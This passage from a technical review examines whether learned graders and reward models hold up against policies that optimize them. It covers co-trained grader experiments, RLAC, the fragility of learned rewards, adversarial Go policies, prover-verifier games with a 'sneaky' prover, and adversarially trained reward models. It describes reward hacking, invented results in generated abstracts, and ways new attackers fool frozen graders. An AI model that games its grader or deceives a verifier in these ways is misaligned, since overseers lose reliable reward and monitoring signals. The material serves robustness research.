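A third of the examples in each grader update came from a replay buffer of the last 500 batches of policy outputs, and each old output was paired with its reference abstract. The reward came from an averaged copy of the grader with ρ = 0.995. When the gate blocked updates, the next update to the copy compensated for the missed steps. After 50 missed steps, for example, it moved the copy about 22% of the way to the trained grader. Together with the limit on skipped updates, this correction avoids the problem described in the section on lagged graders, where a closed gate leaves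 an outdated copy supplying the reward indefinitely.

The run still oscillated, with the grader's accuracy on current outputs repeatedly falling and recovering. The policy's success with outside judges also rose and fell, but it improved overall. Five language models that took no part in training each saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong at most 4% of the time for the untrained policy and for leading commercial models, but about 35% of the time for the trained policy. Experts who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate were wrong 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The gain with experts is less certain because the 55% has a margin of error of nine points.

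A run can oscillate and still improve the policy if each swing concerns a different fault. Suppose generated abstracts differ from real ones first in length, then in vocabulary, and then in how the aims follow from the hypothesis. The policy corrects the length, and its reward rises. The grader then starts penalizing the vocabulary, and the reward falls until the policy corrects that too. The reward curve has the same sawtooth shape as in a run where the policy alternates between exploits A and B, but here each swing removes a fault.

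Two measurements can help tell these cases apart. The first is the grader's accuracy on old outputs, which should fall each time the policy changes if the grader is forgetting. In the grant experiment, it remained high. The second is an outside score, which should rise over several swings if the grader is not forgetting. It did so in the grant experiment and in the poetry run of Cai and colleagues.

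However, high accuracy on old outputs is a weak test of the grader. The grader had already trained on most of them when they were new, and outputs from an earlier, worse policy may be easy to recognize. The researchers also didn't repeat the run without the buffer or the averaged copy, so it isn't clear what either contributed.

The grader learned to recognize what real abstracts look like, and many real abstracts describe preliminary findings. The trained policy described such findings too, although it had only a title and had done no research. One of its abstracts reported that a new treatment had worked in mice with kidney injury. The grader rewarded a convincing account of an experiment whether or not the experiment had taken place. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the grader real results to work from, which would add a reference outside the training loop.

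### A frozen grader and one theme

A run with a smoother reward curve can still be worse. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues asked a policy to write a plausible research abstract without specifying a subject. The reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical, so the policy could learn the subject only from its reward. The researchers compared RAL with a frozen grader, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

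When the policy trained against the frozen grader, its reward rose steadily while its outputs became more alike. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in ecology rather than medicine. Their wording differed, and they contained detailed but invented measurements. With RAL, the reward and the grader's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern, but nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its original level.

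The comparison favours a grader that keeps learning, but the two setups also differed in other ways:

- Haiku compared a generated abstract with a real one and gave a reward of 0 or 1. RAL's grader scored one abstract at a time and gave a probability.
- Haiku had a different design and different training from RAL's grader, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.
- Haiku's instructions said that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. RAL's grader had to learn this from examples.
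- Haiku also decided which of the final abstracts counted as biomedical.

The hint about the subject should have helped the frozen grader, so it can't explain the failure, but the other differences might. In particular, Haiku never trained on the reference abstracts, so the experiment can't distinguish the benefit of learning what the references look like from the benefit of continuing to learn as the policy changes. The researchers could test this by training the Qwen grader on the references and the policy's early outputs, freezing it, and then using it to train the policy.

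### Objections that an outside check has to confirm

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that reads the policy's output and names one specific fault. An outside program then determines the reward by checking for that fault. If the program confirms it, the grader earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

In one task, the policy writes a short biography and the grader flags a claim in it as false. The checking program first confirms that the claim appears in the biography, so the grader can't invent one, and then compares it with Wikipedia. In programming tasks, the grader proposes an input that might make the policy's program fail. The checking program runs the policy's program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results. The policy and the grader both learn through direct preference optimization, which makes successful outputs more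 likely relative to unsuccessful ones.

This arrangement removes two faults of graders that learn to separate the policy's outputs from reference outputs. It doesn't reward the grader for flagging an output merely because the policy wrote it, or for becoming lenient. It also requires fewer checks. With an eight-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with 439,000.

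The researchers also tested the outside check and the grader's learning separately, using a four-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random results from the check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen grader | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained grader | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

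When the check gave random results, the whole gain disappeared, a larger effect than in any of the stabilizer, size or filter tests in this section. But random results are a harsher condition than having no outside check, because they also overrule the grader when it is right. A fairer test would use the grader's own verdict to decide whether a claim is false.

Freezing the grader left the share of correct claims about the same as with a trained grader, but the biographies contained about five fewer claims. The frozen grader also became easy for the policy to avoid. By late in training, the check confirmed only about 19% of the frozen grader's objections, compared with about 40% of the trained grader's. Since roughly 18% of the claims in both sets of final biographies were false, the frozen grader did little better than picking claims at random.

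The programming results support the same conclusion, although the benefit to the policy was small. The share of the frozen grader's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained grader's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved three more than before with the trained grader and one more with the frozen grader.

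An outside check can confirm an objection only if the grader raises it. A grader that never tries an empty list won't reveal that a program fails on one, however reliable the reference solution is. The check for biographies is also limited to the claims that a biography makes, so a policy can leave out the most important event in a person's life without losing any reward.

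## What happens when a new attacker meets the finished grader?

A new attacker can often get high scores from a finished grader for bad work, even if the grader prevented its own training partner from doing so. The graders that have held up best were trained with correct labels from an outside source, against an opponent that was looking for their mistakes.

An attacker here is any policy, including an ordinary reward-trained one, that optimizes the grader's score without having been trained jointly with it. The direct way to test the grader is to freeze it, train a new policy on its scores, and evaluate that policy with an independent check.

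### Scores that training never sets

Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that a GAN's discriminator "does not need to be defined" outside the real and generated data. A small example shows how this affects a new policy.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D. A and B appear equally often in the data, and C and D are bad answers. Halfway through training, the policy sometimes writes C but never D. By the end, it matches the data.

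| Answer | Share of data | Policy halfway | Ideal score halfway | Policy at the end | Ideal score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.56 | 50% | 0.5 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 0.56 | 50% | 0.5 |
| C | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0% | Anything |
| D | 0% | 0% | Anything | 0% | Anything |

At the end of training, the grader's loss has no term for C or D. The grader may still give C a low score because it was once trained on C, but D's score depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose C gets 0.1 and D gets 0.7. The original policy scores 0.5 per answer and never writes D. A new policy that starts by writing all four answers equally often averages 0.45, and can raise this to 0.7 by always writing D.

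Even if C and D both score below ½, the finished grader trains a new policy poorly. The new policy learns to avoid the bad answers, but A and B get the same score, so it can write A every time without lowering its score. The original policy learned the right proportions from a series of graders, each of which lowered the score of whichever answer the policy was overusing. The last grader in the series is flat across the good answers, like the grader at the solution of the Dirac-GAN.

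The more answers are possible, the more likely the grader is to give at least one bad answer a high score, and one is enough for a policy trained to maximize reward. If there are 1,000 kinds of bad answer that the grader never trained on, and each has an independent 1% chance of scoring above ½, the chance that at least one does is 99.996%. A real network's scores aren't independent, and a grader that has learned something general may do much better.

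*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where the discriminator is "arbitrarily defined" in some regions and gives misleading rewards there. To address this, NEAR learns a fixed reward without training a discriminator against the policy.

### Training a new policy from scratch

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this directly on simulated tasks where they knew the true reward. They trained a reward function and a policy together, using comparisons between short stretches of the policy's behaviour. Then they froze the reward function, trained new policies on it from random weights, and measured how well these policies did by the true reward.

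In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers trained each reward function on 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, from about 20,000 steps to 160,000. For each setting, they trained ten reward functions and then trained five new policies on each. Longer training between rounds made the original policy better but the new policies worse.

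This is a form of timescale separation in which the policy learns faster than the reward function. It made the policy better and the reward function worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good running, so the comparisons include few examples of the behaviour between flailing and running. A new policy starts by flailing, and the reward function guides it poorly from there, so it can fail without finding a clever exploit.

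A second experiment used a grid of squares divided into two rooms, with reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy spent most of its time there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. The network had mistakenly given some squares high scores.

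When the researchers averaged five reward networks instead, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policy's performance hardly changed, so an engineer who looked only at that policy would have missed the improvement.

These tasks are simple, and the effect isn't universal. In an even simpler grid, training the original policy for longer did not clearly harm the new ones.

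Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the test with better results. Their method learns a correction to a human-written reward function from comparisons between the current policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy. The correction is biased towards lowering the reward for bad behaviour rather than raising it for good behaviour.

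New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. When training continued for much longer than it had during the repair, the pandemic policy improved further, but the glucose policy got worse. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the original.

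The hand-written reward may explain the better results. It already gives a reasonable score to most situations, including ones the policy never visits, so the learned part only has to correct a few. In a separate test on a small grid world, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random network instead of a hand-written reward.

### Discriminators and small changes

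*Rob-GAN* (2018) argues that gradient penalties and spectral normalization implicitly protect a discriminator against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong judgment. But it observes that a generator easily finds new misleading patterns once the discriminator has learned the old ones. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) reports that generators produce adversarial examples unintentionally during ordinary training.

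Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019) explicitly aimed for this kind of protection in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*. For each generated picture, their method looks for a small change that strongly affects the discriminator, then penalizes the resulting change in the discriminator's score or internal features. With the original GAN loss on CIFAR-10, the FID (lower is better) was 34.3 without a penalty, 30.2 with a gradient penalty and 24.1 with the new penalty on the score. Across 55 randomly chosen configurations, the version that penalizes features gave the best pictures in 37 and the gradient penalty in 11.

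These results measure the quality of the generator's pictures and how reliably training worked, so despite the title, they don't show that the finished discriminators were hard to fool. Zhou and Krähenbühl report no attacks on the finished discriminators and no new generators trained against them. Their definition of robustness also covers only small changes to the current generator's pictures, on average, and a new generator may produce pictures nothing like these.

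### Go programs that kept losing

The most thorough test of repeated adversarial training comes from the board game Go. The defender is a player rather than a grader, but it too must judge positions that an opponent has chosen to mislead it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, although amateurs can beat the adversary. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. It won 97% of games in the original setting.

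Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness through nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new version of the adversary then trained against the frozen KataGo.

The final program beat all the earlier adversaries. The researchers then trained a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions of the program. The table shows how often different adversaries won, depending on how many positions the program examined before each move.

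| Program | Adversary | Positions examined | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| After nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The new adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program, while the last adversary of the nine rounds used 26%. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level when it searches 512 positions per move.

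Training made the program harder to beat. One new adversary almost always lost when the program examined 4,096 positions, but a stronger adversary with more training still won 42% of games even when the program searched much deeper.

Tseng and colleagues attribute the program's success against old adversaries to its training data, which still included games from all previous rounds. These games acted as a replay buffer and prevented forgetting. They didn't protect the program against new attacks, even though these also relied on rings of stones. The rings differed in size, position and what lay inside them, and the program's defence didn't generalize across these differences, which people find unimportant.

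Two other defences failed in a similar way. KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring to its training. KataGo then never lost to the original adversary, but after the adversary was trained further, its win rate rose back to 92%. A program built on a vision transformer, a different network design, lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

The researchers suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks. The obstacle is computing power, since finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defence.

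### An opponent whose job is to mislead

A GAN's generator stops producing bad outputs as it improves, so the discriminator stops learning about them. A *prover-verifier game*, in which the prover is the policy and the verifier is the grader, avoids this by keeping an opponent that earns reward when the verifier accepts its wrong answers.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. In one task, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and sends the verifier one of 16 symbols, always trying to convince it that the prover saw a 1. The prover can send the symbol "1" only if it did see a 1. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier accepted no false claims under either attack. A verifier trained with a cooperative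 prover accepted false claims under both, and its recorded precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) was zero.

In a second task, the prover told the verifier where to look in a small image. The verifier's precision was 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against optimized messages, compared with zero for the cooperatively trained verifier.

These verifiers withstood new attacks, and they were updated quickly, five times per prover update in the first task. But with only 16 symbols, a verifier can encounter every possible message during training, so its scores are constrained on all of them. A language model can write far too many different answers for a grader to encounter them all.

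*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) extended the game to language models that solve grade-school math problems. A single prover earns reward for convincing, correct solutions in its helpful role and for convincing, wrong ones in its sneaky role. A program checks the final answers, so the verifier learns from correct labels.

The paper proves that at a suitable equilibrium of this game, the verifier accepts no wrong solutions. If it accepted one, the sneaky prover would write it, and the verifier could reduce its loss by changing. The proof assumes that the prover can write every possible solution and always finds its best response to the verifier. Language models don't meet these conditions, and no theorem guarantees that training finds the equilibrium. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a game in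 which one model solves the problem and others write the convincing explanations.

In the 2024 experiments, each round began with a new verifier, trained on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trained against the frozen verifier. To test the verifiers, the researchers trained separate provers solely to mislead them. These attackers needed more training steps to find an exploit in verifiers from later rounds.

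That is good evidence of greater robustness, because the attackers were new. But the experiment measured how long an exploit takes to find, so it shows only that attacks became slower. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although poorly chosen settings might also explain the result.

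The method combines frozen verifiers, stored solutions, correct labels and a dedicated opponent, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

### Reward models trained on attacks

Since 2025, researchers have used similar opponents to strengthen general reward models for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* presents one such method, Adv-RM, whose trained adversary succeeded in 79% to 100% of its attacks on three leading reward models, according to human judges. Training an ordinary policy for too long produced successful attacks in only 18% to 24% of cases. A reward model can therefore seem safe when tested with an ordinary policy and still fail against a dedicated attacker.

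The researchers added about 1,000 of the attacks to the training data as examples of bad responses, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack method no longer worked. Policies trained on the strengthened reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In a simulated setting, the best policy was only slightly better than those produced by other methods, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline.

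Adv-RM finds bad responses by comparing two reward models, so it may miss the kinds that both accept, such as a fluent solution with a wrong sum. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too alike. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests several methods of strengthening a reward model, each against several kinds of attack. Two of the methods make scores smoother. One trains the model on embeddings shifted slightly in the most harmful direction, and the other uses a paraphrase penalty, as *reWordBench* did. The combined method trains on the shifted embeddings, edited texts and inserted sentences, but leaves out the paraphrase penalty. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

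| Training | Simple spelling and word edits | Word swaps chosen by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Paraphrase penalty | 92.7% | 98.7% | 2.2% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Smoothness alone gave little protection. Training on edited texts gave much more, but mainly against similar edits. Attacks succeeded so often partly because each could take as many as 512 steps. Combined training raised the average number of steps that word swaps needed from 49 to 83, so the model was harder to fool even where nearly every attack eventually succeeded.

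The researchers then trained new policies on the ordinary and the combined reward models, with two strengths of KL penalty. With the weaker penalty, a language-model judge preferred answers from the policies trained on the combined model in about 46% of comparisons and answers from those trained on the ordinary model in about 42%, with the rest tied. With the stronger penalty, the figures were about 46% and 39%.

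The combined model's policies also tended to stay closer to their starting point, which could mean less exploitation or only that the reward had a weaker pull. The researchers made the second explanation less likely by scaling each model's rewards to have the same spread on the starting policy's answers, although the spread may differ on later answers. The judge's preference is stronger evidence of less exploitation, because a weaker pull alone wouldn't necessarily lead to better answers.

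The most heavily trained reward model had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one, but the policies trained with it were better. A reward model's performance on ordinary pairs of answers therefore does not reliably predict how well it withstands a policy that optimizes for its score.

### When the grader can be thrown away

A grader used only to train one policy may not need to work against new attackers. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge this argument. If the policy only has to work in the environment where it trained, engineers can keep it and discard the reward function. Similarly, GAN users often keep the generator and delete the discriminator.

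The argument works when the grader keeps learning until the end of the run. In the example with four answers, D's score of 0.7 does no harm while the policy never writes D. If the policy starts to write it, D enters the grader's training data and its score falls. The grader only has to be right about what the policy currently writes, and it only has to correct its errors soon enough to stop an exploit from taking over.

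Engineers still have to check the policy. If the grader accepted wrong sums throughout the run, deleting the grader doesn't stop the policy from producing them.

The argument fails when engineers reuse the grader to train another policy, monitor a deployed one or pick the best of many answers. Even without further training, picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers tends to select ones the grader overrates. Reuse can work, as when *EVOLM* used its finished rubric writer to train two new policies successfully. But good benchmark results in such a test don't rule out exploits that the benchmarks don't measure.

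It also fails when the next policy is stronger than the first. A stronger policy can write wrong solutions that the original could not, so the grader has not been trained on them. The Go results show how much the attacker's strength can matter.

A longer run against the fixed grader can have the same effect, because an exploit that was too rare to notice when the first run ended has time to become dominant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' advice to keep the number of steps the same is therefore sensible.

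### The missing comparison

No study appears to have trained the same co-trained grader with and without a stabilizer, frozen both versions, and set new policies against them. The closest experiments each lack one part of this test:

- McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between reward updates and then trained new policies, but their reward function learned from comparisons and not by trying to catch the policy's faults.
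- The study of text scoring models tested smoothness methods against several attacks, but on reward models that had trained without a policy.
- Beigi and colleagues varied the stabilizers of a co-trained grader, but they compared the settings by how well the grader detected known exploits.

A suitable experiment could start from a system that already uses a stabilizer, such as an averaged copy or a gradient penalty. Engineers would train it several times with the stabilizer and several times without, keeping the grader's size, labels and number of updates the same. They would then freeze every grader, train several new policies against each for longer than the original run, and measure the results with a check not used in training.

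A stabilizer changes how the policy behaves, and so changes which outputs the grader learns from. To separate this from any direct effect on the grader, engineers could record the outputs from a stabilized run and train a second grader on them without the stabilizer. If the second grader performed as well against new policies as the stabilized one, the benefit would have come from the training outputs.
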